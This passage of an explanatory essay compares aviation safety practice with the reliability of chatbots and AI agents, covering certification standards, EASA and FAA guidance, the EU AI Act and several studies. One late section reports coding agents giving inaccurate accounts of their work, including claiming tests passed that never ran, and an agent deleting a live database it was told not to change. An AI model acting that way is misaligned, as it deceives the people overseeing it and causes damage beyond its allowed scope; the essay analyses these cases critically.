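| Worst result of the failure | Acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major: much more work for the crew, or possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
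| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last figure comes from a rough calculation. Past records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the total equally:

(10⁻⁶ × 0.1) / 100 = 10⁻⁹

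An engineer can use these targets only if she knows what the system is for. Altitude hold does one job, so she can work out what would happen if it failed. A chatbot may recommend a film one minute and a drug dose the next, and its developer can't know which answers will matter. If it gives one badly wrong answer in 1,000 and a user asks 20 questions an hour, the user will get an average of 0.02 badly wrong answers an hour, which is 2,000 times the acceptable rate for a major failure. That rate would be harmless for film recommendations but alarming for drug doses. Developers publish their models' scores on many tests, but regulators have set no comparable limits for general-purpose chatbots.

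Engineers apply these targets differently to software and hardware. A valve wears out at a rate they can measure, whereas a programming fault is present from the start and causes an error whenever a particular input triggers it. Regulators therefore judge software by how carefully people specified, wrote and tested it. The usual standard, DO-178C, has five levels. Level A, for software that could cause a catastrophe, has 71 objectives. Level D, for software that could cause only a minor failure, has 26, and Level E, for software that can't affect safety, has none.

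At Level A, engineers have to trace the code back to written requirements and show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose a program sounds a warning if the aircraft is low and either its wheels or its flaps are up. The three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough to show that each condition can change the result.

A language model could pass such tests without anyone learning much about it. The program that runs it consists mostly of instructions for multiplying and adding numbers, and answering a single question may run nearly all of them. What the model has learned is stored in billions of numbers, and engineers can't trace each one to a requirement. The FAA's *Technical Discipline*, a page about its work on machine learning, acknowledges that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design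 assurance".

### Known limits and trained users

Pilots may use automatic landing only within certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind. Ong and colleagues contrast this with language models, which can give wrong answers confidently, without any sign that they have reached a limit. Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, but usually because the answer could be harmful rather than because the model is likely to get it wrong.

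A crosswind limit works because wind speed is easy to measure and predicts when landing becomes dangerous. There is no equally good measure for predicting which questions a chatbot will get wrong. A chatbot may correctly name the author of a famous novel but invent one for an obscure novel, even when the two questions are worded almost identically.

Narrower products can come closer to having known limits. A hospital could allow a model to summarise only discharge letters, measure its errors on several thousand of them, and block every other use. But the measurements would apply only to the version it tested. The FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in use, from "learning" systems, which keep adapting and may get worse (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*). Most chatbots are learned systems, because their models stay fixed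 between releases, but a chatbot can still change overnight for its users if the company replaces the model.

Airline pilots also have to qualify on each type of aircraft they fly and keep training on it. According to Ong and colleagues, the European Union requires 48 hours in a simulator every three years. Instructors can use that time to simulate failures a pilot might never meet in her career, which partly makes up for how little she can learn from thousands of uneventful flying hours.

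Most people start using a chatbot without any training, and they rarely get to practise dealing with its failures. Ong and colleagues suggest that doctors practise in simulations where the AI goes wrong, and that hospitals give them "surprise breaks" from AI. They also want doctors to handle some cases without AI, so that hospitals can measure whether the doctors' skills are fading. Training would probably help, but it did not stop the Asiana pilots from misunderstanding their autothrottle or Skitka's students from following wrong instructions.

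### Separate instruments and alarms

A pilot who doubts an altimeter can check it against another, and a programmer who doubts an agent's code can run a test. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her job has no comparable way to check the answer.

A check is less useful if it repeats the machine's mistakes. Suppose an agent reads the date 03/04 as 4 March when the programmer meant 3 April. If the agent also writes the tests, it may make the same mistake in them, and the faulty program will pass. The programmer needs a test based on her own knowledge of what the date means.

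EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, says that an AI tool may not need approval if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output for safety without verifying it, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk. A law firm or a software company could adopt the same rule without waiting for a regulator.

Rules for airliners also require a distinct light and sound when the autopilot disengages, because a pilot has to take over at once. A chatbot has no equivalent moment, since it keeps producing words after it runs out of knowledge. But the autopilot's alarm gives no protection if the autopilot is still on and doing the wrong thing, as it was when Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 descended into the Everglades.

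*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* recommends that developers use a model's confidence to mark doubtful output or hold it back. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time, and its confidence falls below a chosen threshold for 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, it would withhold 6 wrong ones and 9 right ones. Of the 85 it gave, 4 would be wrong, which would cut the error rate from 10% to 4.7%. But users would lose the 9 right answers and get no warning about the 4 remaining errors.

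### Reports of near misses

Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes. The FAA usually does not penalise people for unintentional violations that they report promptly, so they have a reason to describe errors nobody else noticed. Near misses are far more common than crashes, and reports of them let pilots learn from other crews' mistakes before anyone is killed.

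Laws have begun to require AI developers to report incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, companies with the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A Californian law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Both laws are aimed at grave events, so neither would normally bring the equivalent of a near miss to a regulator's attention, such as when a nurse spots and corrects a dose that an AI system invented in a summary. Confidential reporting would suit hospitals and law firms well, but it would still miss every error that nobody noticed.

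### How regulators treat machine learning

EASA divides AI in aviation into four levels. At Level 0 a system processes information without interacting directly with users or affecting decisions. At Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it makes decisions or acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention. EASA wants developers to state a system's purpose and limits, show that its training data represents the conditions it will meet, and test it in both normal and abnormal conditions. Developers must also give the people who use it a job they can realistically do. EASA warns that operators may trust AI too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

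These requirements are not yet final. EASA proposed its first detailed specifications in November 2025. In June, EASA (2026) extended its draft guidance to systems that learn by trial and error and to operations with no human user present. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments on the proposal had closed in March but the agency had not yet published its responses. It also reported that a second proposal would adapt the framework to particular areas of aviation.

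Language models were still a research topic at EASA's September conference. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first AI systems in use to be much narrower. One would warn crews that they might run off the end of a runway, and another would detect nearby aircraft. Engineers can test either against a known right answer, which they can't do for much of the advice people seek from chatbots.

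American regulators are also cautious. Airways reports that, in its roadmap, the FAA favours introducing AI gradually so that assurance methods can develop with experience. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence, even for applications with great potential, such as collision avoidance.

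Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. It requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, and can disregard it or stop the system. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus regulation postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as employment, education and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in products that already have their own EU rules.

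The Act's direct reach is limited even after those dates. Civil aviation comes mainly under its own legislation, so EASA's proposal has to add the Act's requirements to aviation rules. A general chatbot does not become high-risk because somebody consults it about an important decision. Article 14 will therefore not directly govern an airliner's autopilot or most everyday conversations with a chatbot. Where it does apply, Skitka's results suggest that awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it.

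### A language model beside the pilot

*A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) tested a general language model and a purpose-built assistant in a flight simulator, with 23 volunteers randomly assigned to one or the other. The general model was Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model with access to aircraft manuals and other aviation material. Pilots could type or speak questions to it. The purpose-built assistant, LISA, received live data from the simulator, compared it with past accidents and near misses, and gave short warnings without being asked.

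The pilots had to take off from Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado, in a fully loaded light aircraft at 39°C. Hot, thin air reduces the engine's power and the wings' lift. In the first flight the engine was also faulty, turning at 2,500 revolutions per minute when it should have reached at least 2,650. A pilot could pass only by abandoning the take-off. All 11 pilots with the general assistant took off and crashed, while 80% of those with LISA passed.

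The engine worked normally in the second flight, and pilots had two attempts to climb to 14,500 feet. The wind favoured a runway that led towards a canyon, and the handbook said to take off with the flaps up, although most training aircraft take off better with them slightly lowered. All the pilots with LISA succeeded, compared with four of the 11 with the general assistant. Nine of those 11 had stopped using it. The other two got wrong advice from it about the flaps, and both crashed.

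These two crashes are weak statistical evidence against the language model. Five of the nine pilots who ignored it crashed as well. If it had made no difference, the chance that both of its users would be among the seven who crashed was

(7/11) × (6/10) = 0.38

The content of the advice is better evidence, because the wrong flap setting reduces the aircraft's performance. But most of the pilots already held the same mistaken belief about flaps, so the two might have chosen that setting anyway. The model's advice may have done harm by removing a doubt that could have led them to check the handbook.

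The difference between the two assistants is much larger, but it has several possible causes. LISA had live data and gave information unprompted, while the general assistant only answered questions, and a pilot who hasn't noticed that the engine is weak won't ask about it. The experiment had no group without an assistant, so it can't show whether the language model made pilots perform worse overall. Arnold and colleagues also built LISA themselves, chose flights that resembled known accidents, and left out the results of anyone who refused to fly, even though refusing would have been a safe decision. They don't state how many pilots were in LISA's group, though it had at most 12.

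Arnold and colleagues take the nine pilots' decision to stop using the language model as a sign of frustration and lost trust. This is plausible, since the pilots had just crashed while using it and many users found it wordy. The pilots may also have been too busy to hold a conversation during take-off. Either way, an assistant that answers questions well at a desk may be of little use to someone with a few seconds to act.

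### When an agent reports on its own work

A pilot can read her altitude from an instrument that the autopilot doesn't control, but a programmer who gives a task to a coding agent often begins by reading a summary that the agent wrote. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with automatic logs of the agents' actions, using a collection of 5,851 real sessions. On average, an agent's final message referred to 9.4% of its actions. A language model that tried to reconstruct the kinds of action from the message alone scored an average of 0.20, where 1 is perfect.

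Both figures mostly show that the messages were short. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical message had four claims, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. Even a completely honest message with four claims could therefore cover only 4 of the 59 actions, or 7%. A reader who correctly inferred one action from each claim would score 2 × 4 / (4 + 59) = 0.13, and the median score was 0.14. A useful summary leaves out most of what happened, such as the list of files the agent opened. The final message may also have covered only the last of several requests.

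False claims are more worrying than omissions. The researchers hand-checked 99 claims that simple text matching couldn't settle and found support in the logs for only 36. The share of all claims that the logs support is probably higher, because this sample left out the ones that text matching could settle. One agent announced that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files and never run them. A programmer who trusted that message would believe an independent check had taken place.

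Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the more an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of its actions. Part of this pattern results from how they measured it. A report can match the plan better than it matches the log only if the agent departed from the plan, because otherwise the log contains every planned step in order. The finding is still a reason to consult the log when an agent has departed from its plan, and software could help by flagging any claim that tests passed when no test has run.

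Agents can also act outside the task they were given, which an error rate may not show. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. If an agent completes 999 tasks out of 1,000 and deletes a database during the other, its success rate is 99.9%, the same as if it had made a spelling mistake instead. It might even complete a task correctly by using a password it had no permission to use. An altitude-hold system can command the wrong climb, but it cannot open a company's files. A company that uses agents also has to decide what they can access, much as Airbus's flight computers limit how far a pilot can bank. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's logs, 1,148 actions, about one for every five sessions, matched patterns for commands that are hard to undo. Many of these were probably what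 the user wanted, but a mistaken agent could have done lasting damage with any of them.

### Which lessons transfer

The lessons about people transfer best, because they depend on human attention and skill more than on how the machine works. A radiologist who watches an AI system all day is likely to become less alert, as a pilot does, and she needs to read some cases herself to stay in practice. When pilots no longer understand what the automation is doing, their rule, as Ong and colleagues describe it, is to reduce the level of automation step by step, or disengage it and fly by hand. A programmer who can't follow an agent's changes can likewise stop it, ask for one small change at a time, or write the code herself.

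It is harder to justify leaving a chatbot unchecked than an autopilot. A pilot can let the autopilot hold an altitude while she talks to a controller, partly because other people have analysed its failures, set its limits and trained her to use it. A chatbot user who stops checking with the same confidence usually has only her own experience of the chatbot to justify it.

Airlines first introduced automatic landing in clear weather. An organisation can introduce generative AI in a similar way, starting with work whose answers it already knows or can easily check. The errors it finds will help it decide whether the system is reliable enough for similar work that is harder to check. This approach doesn't work for advice that nobody can mark as right or wrong, because the organisation has no checkable cases to start with.
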